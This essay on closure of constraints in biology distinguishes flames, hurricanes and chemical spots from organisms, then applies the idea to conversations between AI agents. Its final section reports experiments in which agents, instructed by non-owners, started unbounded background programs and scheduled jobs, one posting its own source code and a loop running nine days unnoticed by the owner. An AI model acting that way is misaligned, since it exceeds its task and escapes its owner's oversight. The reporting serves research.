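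The result also holds for networks more complicated than a single ring, because every closed set contains a ring. If we start from any member and keep stepping back to a constraint it depends on, we eventually return to one already visited, since the set is finite. The steps between the two visits form a ring. More simply, the slowest constraint in a ring has nothing slower in the ring to depend on.

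Slow dependence is easy to understand, because a ribosome barely changes in the tenth of a second an enzyme takes to finish its work. Fast dependence is stranger, because something that comes and goes quickly has to provide a stable condition for something slow. Montévil and Mossio give the example of alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme that affects how bone takes up minerals. Bone mineralises much more slowly than cells make the enzyme, but the enzyme can still be a constraint on mineralisation because cells keep producing it at a steady rate. New molecules replace those that break down, so the population stays about the same. This stability is statistical and lasts only while the faster process continues.

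In a workshop, short-lived things rarely maintain longer-lasting ones. The bench outlasts the chisel, and the chisel outlasts each cut, but the cuts don't renew the chisel, and the chisel mends the bench only if a carpenter decides to use it that way. In an organism, by contrast, processes that take seconds maintain structures that last for years.

Closure can't be seen at a single moment. A description of an adult mammal has to include constraints on processes that take a fraction of a second, such as nerve signals, and on processes that take much of a lifetime, such as the upkeep of bone. Some, like the heartbeat, work only intermittently. Montévil and Mossio therefore consider the whole network of dependences over a period long enough for every part to have been both used and maintained.

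### Rosen's efficient causes and Kauffman's engine

Closure of constraints combines ideas from two theoretical biologists, Robert Rosen and Stuart Kauffman. In *Life Itself* (1991), Rosen used two of Aristotle's terms to distinguish what a process uses up from what steers it. If an enzyme f turns A into B, then A is the *material* cause of B and f is the *efficient* cause. Rosen held that organisms, and only organisms, are "closed to efficient causation", meaning that the system produces all of its own efficient causes, although matter and energy can enter and leave freely.

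Mossio (2013), in *Closure, causal*, sets out the three groups of efficient causes in Rosen's scheme:

- Metabolism, f, turns A into B.
- Repair, Φ, turns B into f.
- Replication turns f into Φ, with B as its efficient cause.

Rosen used "replication" to mean remaking the repair component, not having offspring. So f produces B, B produces Φ, and Φ produces f, with only A coming from outside.

Montévil and Mossio regard their account as consistent with Rosen's, but they find his too abstract to use. Rosen's diagrams don't show how to pick out the efficient causes among the molecules and membranes a biologist sees under a microscope. B is particularly awkward because it is both material for repair and the efficient cause of replication. The two conditions on constraints address this problem. Under them, whether something is an efficient cause depends on the process and period being considered,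 and one can try to find out by measurement.

Rosen also required all the efficient causes in a system to come from inside it, while Montévil and Mossio allow outside constraints such as C5 to take part. Rosen treated closure as the definition of an organism. Montévil and Mossio hold only that every organism has closure, and leave open whether other things have it too.

Kauffman connected the idea with energy. Gunpowder that burns on an open table gives off heat and smoke but does hardly any work. In a cannon, the barrel forces the hot gas to expand in one direction, and the gas pushes out a ball. Following the chemist Peter Atkins, Kauffman defined work as the release of energy under a constraint such as the barrel.

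Making a cannon's barrel or a steam engine's cylinder and piston also usually takes work, which people do separately. Kauffman proposed that a living system uses some of the work it gets from its constraints to rebuild those constraints. He called this a work-constraint cycle and summed it up as "Work begets constraints beget work." In a cell, enzymes direct the breakdown of sugar so that part of the energy is stored in ATP instead of being lost as heat, and the cell uses ATP to make more enzymes.

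In *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2014) accept this but find it incomplete, because it leaves out how the constraints relate to one another. A system with a single constraint that its own work renews would complete Kauffman's cycle, but an organism has many different constraints, each contributing something the others don't. Mossio and Bich therefore kept Rosen's network, replaced its efficient causes with constraints, and took from Kauffman the flow of energy that the constraints steer and that maintains them.

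### Water that goes round, and feedback that regulates

If closure meant only a circular chain of causes, the water cycle would have it. Clouds produce rain, rain feeds springs and rivers, rivers fill lakes and seas, and evaporation from these forms new clouds. Each stage contributes to the next and, eventually, to itself. According to Mossio and Bich, the philosopher Georg Toepfer concluded that such systems, like organisms, have purposes of their own.

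They disagree, because the stages of the water cycle turn into one another. A cloud shrinks as it becomes rain, whereas an enzyme speeds up the production of a substance without turning into it, and is still there for the next round. The water cycle's constraints, as far as it has any, are things like the slope of the land, which directs the water without changing much as the water runs past. Water doesn't originally create these slopes. Movements of the Earth's crust raise the mountains, and the sun provides the heat for evaporation. The water cycle therefore lacks closure of constraints, because it doesn't produce the things that direct it.

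Mossio and Bich acknowledge that water changes its own constraints, but they deny that the water cycle owes its existence to these changes. A river can cut a canyon a kilometre deep, and the canyon then determines where the river flows. But if no river ever altered its bed, rain would still fall, run downhill and evaporate.

That seems right for the water cycle as a whole. It is less convincing for a particular river, which may well flow where it does because its own water cut the channel. The channel constrains the passing water and affects where further erosion takes place, so it helps to maintain itself. But that doesn't meet the definition of closure, which requires each constraint to depend on *another*. It is also hard to see how the river's bends and sandbanks could produce one another in a ring, because a bend mostly affects what lies downstream of it.

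Life complicates the example, because trees return water to the air and their roots hold riverbanks in place. Mossio and Bich restrict their claim to the water alone, and they allow that ecosystems, or even climate systems that include organisms, might be closed. *Closure of Constraints in the Earth System*, a preprint, explores this possibility for the whole planet. It acknowledges that attempts to apply closure to ecosystems have run into persistent difficulties, including how to decide where one ecosystem ends and another begins.

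Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) complain in *Genealogies of organizational closure* that researchers often conflate closure with feedback, recursive algorithms and biochemical cycles. A thermostat and a heater, for example, have feedback without closure. The thermostat measures a room's temperature and turns the heater on or off, and the heater changes the temperature that the thermostat measures next, but neither device builds the other.

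Cells contain feedback loops too. *Biological Organization* describes a chain of reactions whose end product can bind to the first enzyme in the chain and switch it off. Production slows when the product builds up and resumes when it runs low, which keeps the amount fairly steady. The loop does not make the enzymes, which must already be present for it to work. Feedback of this kind can be part of a closed system, and in organisms it usually is, but finding a feedback loop is not evidence of closure. Establishing closure requires finding out where the loop's parts come from.

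### Closed, but not independent

Closure concerns only the relations among constraints, so it is compatible with the flow of matter and energy that every organism needs. A closed organism can also depend on constraints outside itself. Human beings, for example, lack a working version of an enzyme that most mammals use to make vitamin C. They get the vitamin mainly from plants, and without it they can't make sound collagen, the protein that strengthens the walls of blood vessels. After some months without it, the vessels start to leak, which is one of the signs of scurvy. The plant's enzymes are in the position of C5, because they help to maintain constraints in the human body but the human body does nothing to maintain them (setting farming aside). People are still closed, because their vessels, hearts, lungs and enzymes depend on one another.

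Montévil and Mossio hold that closure is always relative to a set of outside conditions, some of which are themselves constraints. If those conditions change, closure may fail. A fish, for example, has closure in water but soon loses it on a beach. The test for closure is therefore whether a set of constraints within the system maintain one another, given what the surroundings supply. The system does not have to make everything it needs, since no organism does.

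Montévil and Mossio draw the boundary of a closed system around the largest set of mutually dependent constraints that anyone has been able to describe. The heart and lungs depend on each other, but they don't count as a closed system because both also depend on other organs, such as the liver and kidneys. Nobody has a complete list of constraints for any organism, so in practice every description is partial. The rule causes trouble when two organisms rely on each other closely, because the largest set then includes both and neither would be closed by itself.

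Montévil and Mossio's solution is to measure how tightly dependences are packed together in space, which they call the tendency to closure. If a small region inside one of two cells that need each other gradually expands, the number of dependences inside it rises steeply until the region includes the whole cell, levels off, and rises again when the region reaches the second cell. The flat stretch marks the boundary. Unlike closure itself, the tendency to closure comes in degrees. They expect it to be higher for a free-living single-celled organism than for one cell of an animal, and higher for a single bacterium than for a biofilm, a layer of bacteria living together. They present the measure as preliminary and illustrate it with an invented pair of cells.

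A single cell in the wall of an artery has closure of its own, with its own membrane, enzymes and ribosomes. It does almost nothing to direct blood flow, and if it dies the artery carries on as before. Under the difference condition, the wall is therefore a constraint on blood flow but the individual cell is not. The body's closed set contains the wall but not the cell, so the cell and the body can each be closed, one inside the other.

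## Where the line between a flame and an organism falls

Moreno, Mossio and their co-authors have drawn the line between flames and organisms in two ways. In 2009, Mossio and colleagues held that flames have closure but lack differentiation. Since about 2013, the group has held that flames lack closure. The difference is mostly in what they mean by "closure". But the 2009 paper also derived goals and norms from closure, and the later work leaves it unclear whether a flame still has them.

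### What a flame had in 2009

In the broader sense Mossio and colleagues used in 2009, a system has closure when a large-scale pattern helps sustain the small-scale activity that produces it. They found closure in flames, hurricanes, whirlwinds and some oscillating chemical reactions.

They used this circle to defend a kind of explanation that scientists usually distrust. Explaining why a process exists by its effects seems to put the cause after the effect. This problem doesn't arise in a flame, because the heat from burning at one moment makes burning possible at the next. "Because it releases heat" is therefore part of a sound explanation of why a candle is still burning. Philosophers call such explanations teleological. On the 2009 account, the goals of a self-maintaining system are the stable states in which it can go on existing.

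The argument for norms is similar. A flame must vaporise wax or go out, so vaporising wax matters to the flame's existence, whatever an onlooker thinks. Mossio and colleagues concluded that the conditions a system needs to exist are the norms for its activity, and they accepted this for flames and hurricanes too. They denied only that the parts of a flame have functions.

### Three conditions for a function

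On this account, a part of a system has a function if it meets three conditions:

1. It contributes to maintaining the system's organisation.
2. That organisation produces and maintains the part.
3. The system is differentiated.

The heart meets all three. It keeps nutrients moving through the body, the body builds and repairs it, and the body also produces many other structures that contribute in other ways. Other cases fail one condition each:

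| Case | Contributes? | Produced by the system? | Differentiated system? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy heart | Yes | Yes | Yes | Has a function |
| Heart that can't pump properly | No | Yes | Yes | Malfunctions |
| Oxygen, for an animal | Yes | No | Yes | Useful, but has no function |
| Hot gas in a candle flame | Yes | Yes | No | Has no function |

A part's contribution doesn't have to be vital to count as a function. People can live without sight, though not without a pumping heart. Eyes still have a function because a sighted person relies on them to find food and move around, and has to reorganise these activities after losing them.

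Under these conditions, an animal's reproductive organs have no function for the animal, because they don't maintain it. Mossio and colleagues accept this awkward result. They suggest that the organs have a function in a larger system of successive generations, but they admit that nobody has yet worked out a theory of such systems.

Flames fail only the requirement of differentiation, which is that a system produce distinct parts that contribute in different ways. Each part has to be a structure with its own location. A candle flame contains wax vapour, oxygen, soot and many short-lived fragments of molecules, but according to Mossio and colleagues they all form a single pattern that keeps the flame burning. A cell meets the requirement because its membrane and DNA, for example, are separate structures, and each does something the other can't.

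The paper illustrates the step from one contribution to several with an autocatalytic set, a group of catalysts that speed up one another's production. The smallest such set has a single member, which makes copies of itself. However complicated this molecule is, the set does only one thing to keep itself going. Suppose some of the catalysts start making a different molecule, and these new molecules form a membrane that surrounds the set and stops raw materials from drifting away. The system now makes two kinds of part that help maintain it in different ways, and Mossio and colleagues would attribute a function to each.

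Some cases fall between a flame and an organism. *On the naturalisation of teleology* (García-Valdecasas, 2021) describes a set of three catalysts in which A speeds up the production of B, B that of C, and C that of A. It is hard to tell whether this ring is differentiated in the 2009 sense, since the catalysts float in the same mixture and do the same sort of job. Under the 2015 definition it seems to have closure, provided the catalysts work at different speeds, because each is a constraint that depends on another and helps to produce another. Both definitions separate a flame from a bacterium, but they may classify a bare ring of catalysts differently.

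### How "closure" narrowed

Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013) described closure as a regime in which a set of constituents produce and maintain one another. Montévil and Mossio (2015) added that the constituents could not exist in isolation. Under these definitions, a loop between one pattern and its own molecules no longer counts as closure. The definitions in effect require differentiation, since constraints can only depend on one another if there are several of them.

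In passages that García-Valdecasas quotes from *Biological Autonomy* (2015), Moreno and Mossio attribute minimal self-determination to simpler systems and reserve "closure" for collective self-determination. In an organism, they write, constraints cannot maintain themselves "individually or locally", and each exists only insofar as it contributes to the organisation that maintains it. They call the step from minimal to collective self-determination a qualitative change, which goes together with an increase in complexity. An organism also takes over conditions "over which dissipative structures have no influence or control".

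The book is less clear about goals. When discussing teleology, Moreno and Mossio describe a self-maintaining system whose activity helps maintain some of the conditions it needs, and they repeat the 2009 idea that what such a system does can explain why it exists. This description fits a flame. Yet Winning and Bechtel (2016), in *Review of Biological Autonomy*, take the book to mean that only systems with closure of constraints are truly teleological. Mossio and Bich considered whether dissipative structures might be a non-biological case of self-determination and, according to García-Valdecasas, accepted the possibility with some reluctance. Whether a flame has goals in even a minimal sense therefore remains open.

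### Three contributions from one flame

A flame keeps up its own temperature, vaporises wax and drives convection, but it isn't differentiated, because differentiation requires different parts to make different contributions and the same body of hot gas has all three effects. Nobody can remove the part of a flame that draws in air and leave the part that vaporises wax, whereas a drug can stop a cell's ribosomes while its membrane stays intact for some time.

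The rim of a candle is a harder case. Michael Faraday explained in his lectures on the candle that the air drawn up by the flame cools the outer edge of the wax, so the edge stays solid and forms a cup around the melted wax in the middle. The flame shapes this cup, which is a distinct structure in its own place and provides a steady supply of liquid fuel, which the hot gas doesn't. By the 2009 wording, a candle with a good rim comes close to being differentiated. If someone pares the rim away, wax runs down the side and the flame may flicker or smoke, but it usually keeps burning. The rim could still have a function, since eyes have one even though people can live without them.

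The later definition handles the rim better. Under it, a constraint steers a process without supplying energy to it, so the rim is a constraint on the liquid wax, which it holds in place. Closure requires at least one more constraint, and the only candidate is the flame, which doesn't qualify because it melts the wax by giving up heat to it. One could try to separate the flame's shape from its heat, as Montévil and Mossio separate the heart's architecture from its fuel. But a heart keeps its chambers and fibres between beats, while a flame has no structure left once the burning stops.

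### The eye of a hurricane

A hurricane seems more differentiated than a flame. It has a calm eye at its centre, an eyewall around the eye, and long spiral bands of rain further out. These regions also do different things. Most of the strongest updrafts are in the eyewall. In the eye, air sinks and warms, which helps keep the surface pressure low.

Mossio and colleagues nevertheless class hurricanes with flames, as systems that make only one contribution to their own maintenance. The best argument for this is that the eye, the eyewall and the rainbands are regions of a single airflow, and when one produces another, it often does so by turning into it. In strong storms, for example, rainbands sometimes join into a second ring outside the eyewall. This ring intercepts the moist air that sustains the eyewall, so the eyewall dies away and the outer ring contracts to replace it. This is more like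 a cloud turning into rain than a ribosome building an enzyme, because the bands do not remain as a separate structure that maintains the eyewall.

It could be argued that a hurricane's eye and eyewall support each other. Low pressure in the eye draws air inward, and rising air in the eyewall helps to drive the sinking in the eye. The eyewall also lasts much longer than any parcel of air takes to pass through it, as a constraint should. But closure requires dependences at different time scales, and the eye and eyewall form, change and fade over much the same hours. This probably keeps the hurricane on the flame's side of the line, but only under the later definition. With the 2009 wording alone, it would be fairly difficult to explain why an eyewall has no function.

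### Whether closure gives a system norms

García-Valdecasas accepts that closure describes something real about organisms but denies that it explains why anything is good or bad for them. On this view, a process has a goal only if it happens for the good of something, and Moreno and Mossio never argue that closure exists for anyone's benefit. They describe how constraints causally support one another. Showing that one thing is necessary for another doesn't show that it has a purpose. A heart is necessary for circulating the blood, but also for having a heart attack, which nobody thinks is its function.

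A heart attack does not help maintain the body, so it fails the first of the 2009 conditions and is not a good counterexample to them. Mossio and colleagues could also identify a beneficiary, the system that would otherwise cease to exist.

The rest of the objection is harder to answer. A flame will go out unless it vaporises wax, but it doesn't follow that going out is bad for the flame. That conclusion needs the further premise that a self-maintaining system ought to continue. Mossio and colleagues say that such a system's activity has an "intrinsic relevance" for it because its existence depends on that activity. A critic can accept the dependence and still ask why it creates a standard. Anyone who finds their argument convincing for a bacterium also has to explain why it doesn't work equally well for a candle flame.

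García-Valdecasas prefers the anthropologist Terrence Deacon's theory of teleodynamics. It starts from the claim that self-organising systems undermine themselves by using up, as fast as possible, the differences in energy or matter that drive them. Scientists disagree about how general this principle is. Deacon proposes that two such processes can hold each other back. His model, the autogen, contains catalysts that produce one another and a by-product that assembles itself into a shell, like the protein coat of a virus. Shells tend to form where the catalysts are most active, so the catalysts get enclosed. The reactions can then stop altogether, leaving an inert package. If the shell breaks where raw materials are available, the reactions start again and build a new one, or sometimes more than one.

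García-Valdecasas holds that the beneficiary is the whole formed by the two processes, because together they preserve something that neither is on its own. This may well be a better description of how a system resists falling apart, but it is less clear that it explains benefit. García-Valdecasas acknowledges that critics may object that the theory assumes the benefit and norms it is supposed to explain.

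The autogen also closely resembles the autocatalytic set that starts making a membrane. The two theories disagree about norms, but they place the decisive step at nearly the same point in chemistry. Someone who doubts that either theory yields norms can still use the line between flames and organisms, because it depends only on which constraints produce which.

### Closure as a modelling choice

Some of these difficulties become less serious if we treat closure as a model instead of a strict definition of life. Anyone who applies it has to choose a process and a time scale first. A red blood cell is a constraint on some of the reactions inside it, but in a study of the whole circulation it is part of what flows. As a model, closure is like Carnot's idealised engine, which nobody can build but which helps engineers understand real ones. The value of closure then depends on whether it leads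 to good experiments, and borderline cases matter less.

The philosopher Justin Garson has collected several such cases. In one, gas leaks into a laboratory and knocks out any scientist who tries to seal the leak. The leak helps itself continue, but nobody would say that knocking people out is its function. The leak fails both versions of the account, because it makes only one contribution to its own persistence and the gas does nothing to produce or repair the hole. If it had met either one, a modeller could still reply that every general model fits some things that nobody meant it to cover.

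Winning and Bechtel give another reason to think that the choice of description matters. They find the general idea of a closed set of constraints highly compelling, but they object to using time scales to define a constraint. Some biological constraints change through construction or repair on the same time scale as the processes they steer. They suggest starting instead from the biophysicist Howard Pattee's idea that constraints appear only in a description that leaves out some detail. A complete physical description, which follows every particle, already determines what happens, so a constraint would add nothing to it.

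If this is right, whether something is a constraint depends partly on how we describe the system. But closure can still be tested, because once a researcher has chosen the parts, the process and the period, an experiment can show whether one part maintains another.

### Spots that move, divide and disappear

A simulation can show how lifelike a system can be without closure. Froese, Virgo and Ikegami (2014), in *Motility at the origin of life*, studied a simple chemical system called the Gray-Scott model, in which two substances react on a flat surface. A is food. B speeds up its own production: when two molecules of B meet one of A, the A turns into a third B. B also decays into waste. Fresh A enters everywhere from a surrounding solution, and both substances diffuse across the surface. If a and b are their concentrations, then

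∂a/∂t = D_A∇²a − ab² + r(1 − a)

∂b/∂t = D_B∇²b + ab² − kb

The first term on the right of each equation describes diffusion. The reaction removes A and adds B at the rate ab², where b is squared because the reaction needs two molecules of B. Food enters at the rate r(1 − a), so the supply stops when a reaches the outside concentration of 1. B decays at the rate kb.

The square creates a threshold. Leaving diffusion aside, B increases only where ab² is greater than kb, which means ab must be greater than k. Since a is at most 1, b must also be greater than k. In one version of the model k is 0.0942, so the concentration of B must be at least about 9% of the outside concentration of food. A trace of B dies out, but a large enough patch can grow. Under the same conditions, the surface can therefore either stay empty or keep a spot, which makes the system bistable, like a candle.

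With suitable values of r and k, B forms round spots. In the middle of a spot, B forms quickly and spreads outward. Near the edge, there is too little B to keep the reaction going, so B decays faster than it forms. The spot keeps its shape while its molecules come and go. It has no membrane, and its edge is a gradual fall in the concentration of B.

Froese and colleagues used a virtual pipette to add and remove chemicals near the spots. A spot moved towards added food and divided in two when it got too much. When they removed chemicals next to a spot, it moved away, so they could chase spots around the surface. If the pipette came too close too fast, the spot disappeared. A spot can move without a steering mechanism because B grows faster on the side with more food and decays on the other side. Each spot also uses up the food around it, which keeps neighbouring spots apart.

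On an even surface a spot stays where it is, because it grows equally on all sides. In one variant of the model, waste slows the reaction. A spot then moves away from its own waste, leaving a trail that keeps it moving. One spot travelled in a spiral, ended up surrounded by waste and disappeared.

Froese and colleagues class the spots with hurricanes and organisms as precarious, individuated dissipative structures. "Precarious" means that enough disruption ends the structure's self-maintenance. "Individuated" means that the structure's own processes confine it to one region. A hurricane is precarious because it breaks down when it loses its supply of heat, and individuated because its own circulation holds it together over the open sea. A spot disappears if B falls below the threshold, and the balance between reaction, diffusion and decay keeps it compact. Bénard cells, by contrast, re-form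 after someone stirs the liquid, as long as the heating continues, and they fill whatever dish the experimenter provides. A candle flame is precarious, but its location depends partly on the wick.

This category includes things on both sides of the line between flames and organisms, so belonging to it is not evidence of closure. Froese and colleagues do not claim that the spots are alive. They describe the spots' movement as a by-product of the reactions that maintain them, whereas organisms have specialised processes that regulate behaviour. In an ordinary spot, as in a flame, a single pattern of concentration is responsible for both maintenance and movement.

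Another variant comes closer to the line between a flame and an organism. Froese and colleagues added a second catalyst, C, which feeds on B the way B feeds on A. A small patch of C can follow a spot like a tail. It consumes B on one side of the spot, so the spot grows away from it and the tail follows. The pair keeps moving even where food is evenly spread. On an undisturbed surface, spots without tails eventually crowded out those with tails. The researchers then repeatedly removed the food from randomly chosen squares in the right half of the surface. Spots with tails survived there because they moved into the emptied areas faster. They often passed on their tails when they divided, and a spot without a tail could pick one up from a passing neighbour.

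Froese and colleagues argue that a spot with a tail meets the 2009 requirement of differentiation, because the tail is a distinct structure in its own place and contributes movement. The claim is reasonable by that standard, which allows a contribution to be helpful in some environments without being vital.

However, the spot and its tail do not have closure of constraints, because the tail starves without the spot but the spot doesn't need the tail to survive. B is also food for C, so it is material for the process rather than a constraint on it. The tail helps spots spread before local food runs out, but no part of a spot wears out without one.

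### Three classes, and a test for dependence

These examples suggest three classes, which differ in what steers the processes involved:

| Class | What steers it | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cycle | Outside constraints only | Water cycle |
| Self-maintaining pattern | Outside constraints, and one pattern that keeps up a condition it needs | Candle flame, hurricane, ordinary spot |
| Closure | Outside constraints, and several inside that maintain one another | Bacterium, animal |

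A few systems are hard to place. Bénard cells are self-maintaining patterns if the pattern contributes to its own persistence, as Prigogine held, but closer to a cycle if the sceptics are right. The ring of three catalysts has closure on a literal reading of the 2015 definition, although it can do much less than a bacterium.

A researcher can test whether one constraint depends on another by blocking the second and seeing whether the first decays. For example, bacterial enzymes depend on ribosomes, which antibiotics such as tetracycline block. The enzymes already in the cell keep working at first, but nothing replaces them as they break down, and the reactions they catalyze slow.

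The result is positive only if the other constraint decays. It isn't enough for its process to stop, because a bakery that runs out of flour can still have a sound oven. The researcher also has to wait long enough, since most enzymes would remain after a few minutes without new proteins. Outside supplies need to stay the same, and the blocking agent must not damage the second constraint directly. The researcher can check for such damage by replacing what is missing. If fresh enzymes from another source restore the reactions, the loss of enzymes was probably the cause.

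A negative result can mislead if the system has a backup. People who donate a kidney usually stay healthy, but this doesn't show that the body can do without kidneys. The researcher would have to block both the part being tested and its backup.

The test gives different results for the other two classes. If someone dams a river, the water cycle changes course, but the mountains that direct it don't wear away for lack of water. If someone puts a jar over a candle, the flame uses up the oxygen and goes out, but the wick remains and anyone can light it again. This shows that the flame needs air but was not maintaining a second constraint.

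A hurricane could produce a false positive. When it moves over land and loses its supply of heat, the eye, the eyewall and the rainbands fade together because they are parts of the same airflow. To avoid this mistake, the researcher first has to show that each part meets the conditions for a constraint.

One positive result establishes one dependence, and closure requires a closed loop of them. The researcher therefore has to block the constraint that decayed, see what decays next, and continue until the chain returns to its starting point. In a bacterium this can take just two steps. Blocking ribosomes with tetracycline shows that enzymes depend on them. Another antibiotic, rifampicin, blocks the enzyme that copies genes into RNA, including the RNA in ribosomes, so the cell can't build new ribosomes and gradually loses the ones it has.

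## Conversations between AI agents that do not end

A conversation between two AI agents resembles a flame if each message brings about the next. In many experiments, however, the next message would come anyway, because a program calls the two models in turn for a fixed number of rounds. Here, a turn is *guaranteed* if the program will call the next agent whatever the last message contains, and *elicited* if it comes only when the last message leads the other agent to answer. Knowing which kind of turn an exchange has resolves most of the disagreement about whether such exchanges sustain themselves.

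### What steers a two-agent exchange

Suppose a harness connects agents A and B. It adds A's message to B's context, calls B's model, adds the answer to A's context, and so on. Each call is a process that produces a message. In the terms used for flames and organisms, the parts of the exchange are these:

| Part | Role | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing | The flow, which stops when the power does | A data centre |
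| Weights | Constraint on every call | The company that trained the model |
| Harness | Constraint on when calls happen and what text goes into them | Programmers |
| Account budget | The spending limit is a constraint; the money runs down, like wax | The owner |
| Transcript | Constraint on the next call | The exchange itself |

Only the transcript comes from the exchange. Over a single call, it meets both conditions for a constraint, because a different transcript would lead to a different message, and the call adds a message at the end without changing the existing text. The transcript also supplies no energy.

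The messages form a chain, which isn't yet closure. Message 4 steers the call that produces message 5, but no later message produces message 4. We get a ring only if we treat A's recent messages as one lasting constraint and B's as another, so that each helps to produce the other. On a literal reading of the 2015 definition, this might count as closure if the two agents take different lengths of time to answer, as with the ring of three catalysts.

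The blocking test gives a reason to doubt that. A bacterium gradually loses its enzymes once its ribosomes are blocked, but when someone switches off agent B, A's messages remain unchanged, and the owner can resume the conversation from them a year later. Old messages drop out of the context once the transcript outgrows the context window, but only because new messages push them out, so a stopped conversation loses none.

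A running conversation does renew its style. Once early poetic messages drop out of the context, later messages will probably stay poetic only if the recent ones are.

An ordinary exchange doesn't maintain the weights or the harness. The messages don't replace a failed disk or a corrupted copy. A company might train a later model on saved conversations, but people would make that decision, and the training would produce new weights. The exchange only uses up the budget. The harness is less clear-cut, because some agents can edit their own files and schedule their own tasks.

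### The exchange that lasted nine days

Shapira and colleagues gave each of their agents its own virtual machine and let the agents talk to people and to each other on Discord, a messaging service. Their work on loops began by accident, when some agents seemed to be answering each other without end and their owner panicked and took one of them, Flux, offline. The owner had not been able to tell that a user was keeping the exchange going by prompting the agents every few messages to write more.

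The researchers then tried to cause a real loop. In each of four attempts, someone other than the owner gave the instructions:

1. Ash, another agent, had to check its files for recent changes and keep checking until there were none. It found one changed file, waited about three minutes with longer and longer pauses, and stopped.
2. Ash had to write the time of its last check into the file it was monitoring, so that every check would cause a new change. Ash wrote two small programs, one to update the file and one to watch it, and announced that the setup was complete. Both programs ran with no stopping condition, but they no longer needed the model.
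3. Ash had to contact Flux and compare notes on their projects. Flux took its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code so that the two could compare. Ash described the mistake correctly but did nothing about it. After about six minutes, Flux resolved the confusion and ended the conversation.
4. Both agents had to answer each message from the other with their thoughts and a follow-up question. A question about how agents coordinate started them off. This exchange went on for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens.

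Over nine days, 60,000 tokens averages about 280 an hour, or roughly 200 words. A loop can therefore last a long time with little activity, which may be one reason the owner took more than a week to intervene. No turn limit of the kind that Hou and colleagues find in common agent frameworks stopped the loop earlier.

The third and fourth attempts used the same two agents, both running on the model Kimi K2.5. The most obvious difference between the attempts is the standing instruction to reply. Each was run only once, so chance could have played a part, but the instruction probably kept the later conversation going, rather than any general tendency of the agents to keep talking.

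During those nine days, the agents also designed a protocol for coordinating with each other and wrote it up as a skill, a set of instructions that an agent can load when it needs them. Flux set up a scheduled job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash. The skill and the scheduled job are relevant to whether the exchange had distinct parts.

### When a program supplies every turn

Researchers who study long conversations between models usually fix the number of turns in advance. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates on each of 20 controversial topics, with one agent assigned to support a statement and the other to oppose it. Both agents ran on the same model in "self-play" and on different models in "mixed play".

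The researchers looked for something like attractors in the text of the debates. In mathematics, an attractor is a state, or set of states, that a system moves towards from many different starting points, as a marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom. They turned each message into a list of 384 numbers representing its content and style, then subtracted the average for the topic so that debates on different topics could be compared. In self-play, the different models' debates started in much the same region of this space, but each model's debates moved towards their own region as the turns went by.

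To measure how distinct these regions were, Ko and Geiping used a basin separation score. Take a model's final messages. Let W be their average squared distance from their own centre, and let d² be the average squared distance between them and the final messages of the nearest other model. The score is

S = d² / W

The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping take a score above one as a sign that a model's region is separate from its nearest neighbour.

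That threshold is too easy to pass. The average squared distance between two sets of points always equals the spread of the first, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance D² between their centres. If W′ is the spread of the neighbour, then

S = (W + W′ + D²) / W = 1 + (W′ + D²) / W

so the score can't fall below one. Two models whose final messages had the same centre and the same spread would each score 2. Four of the eight models scored less than that: Nemotron, Grok 4.1 (1.55), GPT-4.1 nano (1.81) and Claude Opus (1.84, from debates of only ten turns). A low score doesn't rule out separate regions either, because with 384 numbers two groups can differ clearly in one respect while varying widely in others. The score alone settles very little.

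The two checks are better evidence. In the first, Ko and Geiping gave both agents the neutral role of "discussant", and the conversations still moved into regions that differed by model, so the debating roles probably didn't create the pattern. In the second, they repeated some of the debates with three random seeds, which are numbers that set the random choices in a model's output. The repeats ended in similar places.

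In most pairs, the transcript influences the style of later messages, rather than each model keeping to its own style once the opening prompt is far behind. Mixed play tests this by changing the transcript while keeping the model the same. Across 17 pairs, the two agents' final messages were on average 23.6% closer together than in self-play. The figure ranged from 68% for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano to slightly below zero for Grok 4.1 with Gemini Flash. Claude Haiku moved least towards its partners, which started to comment more on the conversation itself, as Claude Haiku often does.

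*Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) describes an experiment in which two models continued each other's text from a seed sentence, without system instructions or shared memory. It reports that many of the conversations became repetitive after some steps, and that both models then kept producing text similar to what they received. Each output was at most 50 tokens long and often broke off mid-sentence, leaving the other model to continue it.

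### From "spiritual bliss" to endless goodbyes

The best-known pattern of this sort appears in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the tests the company ran before releasing the model. Anthropic had two copies of the model talk to each other, with prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100% of these conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other effusively, and by 30 turns most were exchanging spiritual or poetic messages, often with emoji or Sanskrit words. One transcript contained the same spiral emoji 2,725 times. Anthropic called this pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor and wrote that it had not trained the model to behave this way.

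A researcher who set up early experiments of this kind recalls in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that basically all the conversations followed the same course, though they differed in flavour and in exactly where they ended. The same pattern also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions in automated tests where Claude Opus 4 had a task or role, sometimes a harmful one.

Later models behave differently. For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns with each of several models. The blissful ending appeared in 32% of conversations with Claude Opus 4.1 and in none from the 4.5 generation onward. Most conversations between copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 (66%) or of Claude Opus 4.6 (57%) dwindled to single emoji. With Mythos Preview, 55% ended in coherent but circular talk about being unable to end the conversation. Anthropic's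 *System Cards* for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) and for the 5.1 versions (September 2026) list no section on such conversations, so there may be no comparable figures for newer models.

How these conversations end depends heavily on the weights, since very similar set-ups ended differently with different models. But the weights don't explain why the conversations last 30 turns. In one excerpt from Mythos Preview, a copy promises to send no more symbols, then sends a turtle emoji two messages later because the harness had called the model again and it had to output something. Some conversations between Claude models continued even when the messages were only blank space.

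Blank messages are a nearly ideal test of whether content keeps an exchange going, because if the exchange continues without content, something else must be sustaining it. An exchange with guaranteed turns is therefore a cycle, like the water cycle, because everything that ensures the next turn comes from outside. But each message does make later messages more likely to share its style. In this respect the exchange resembles Bickhard's chemical bath, with the harness playing the role of the pump.

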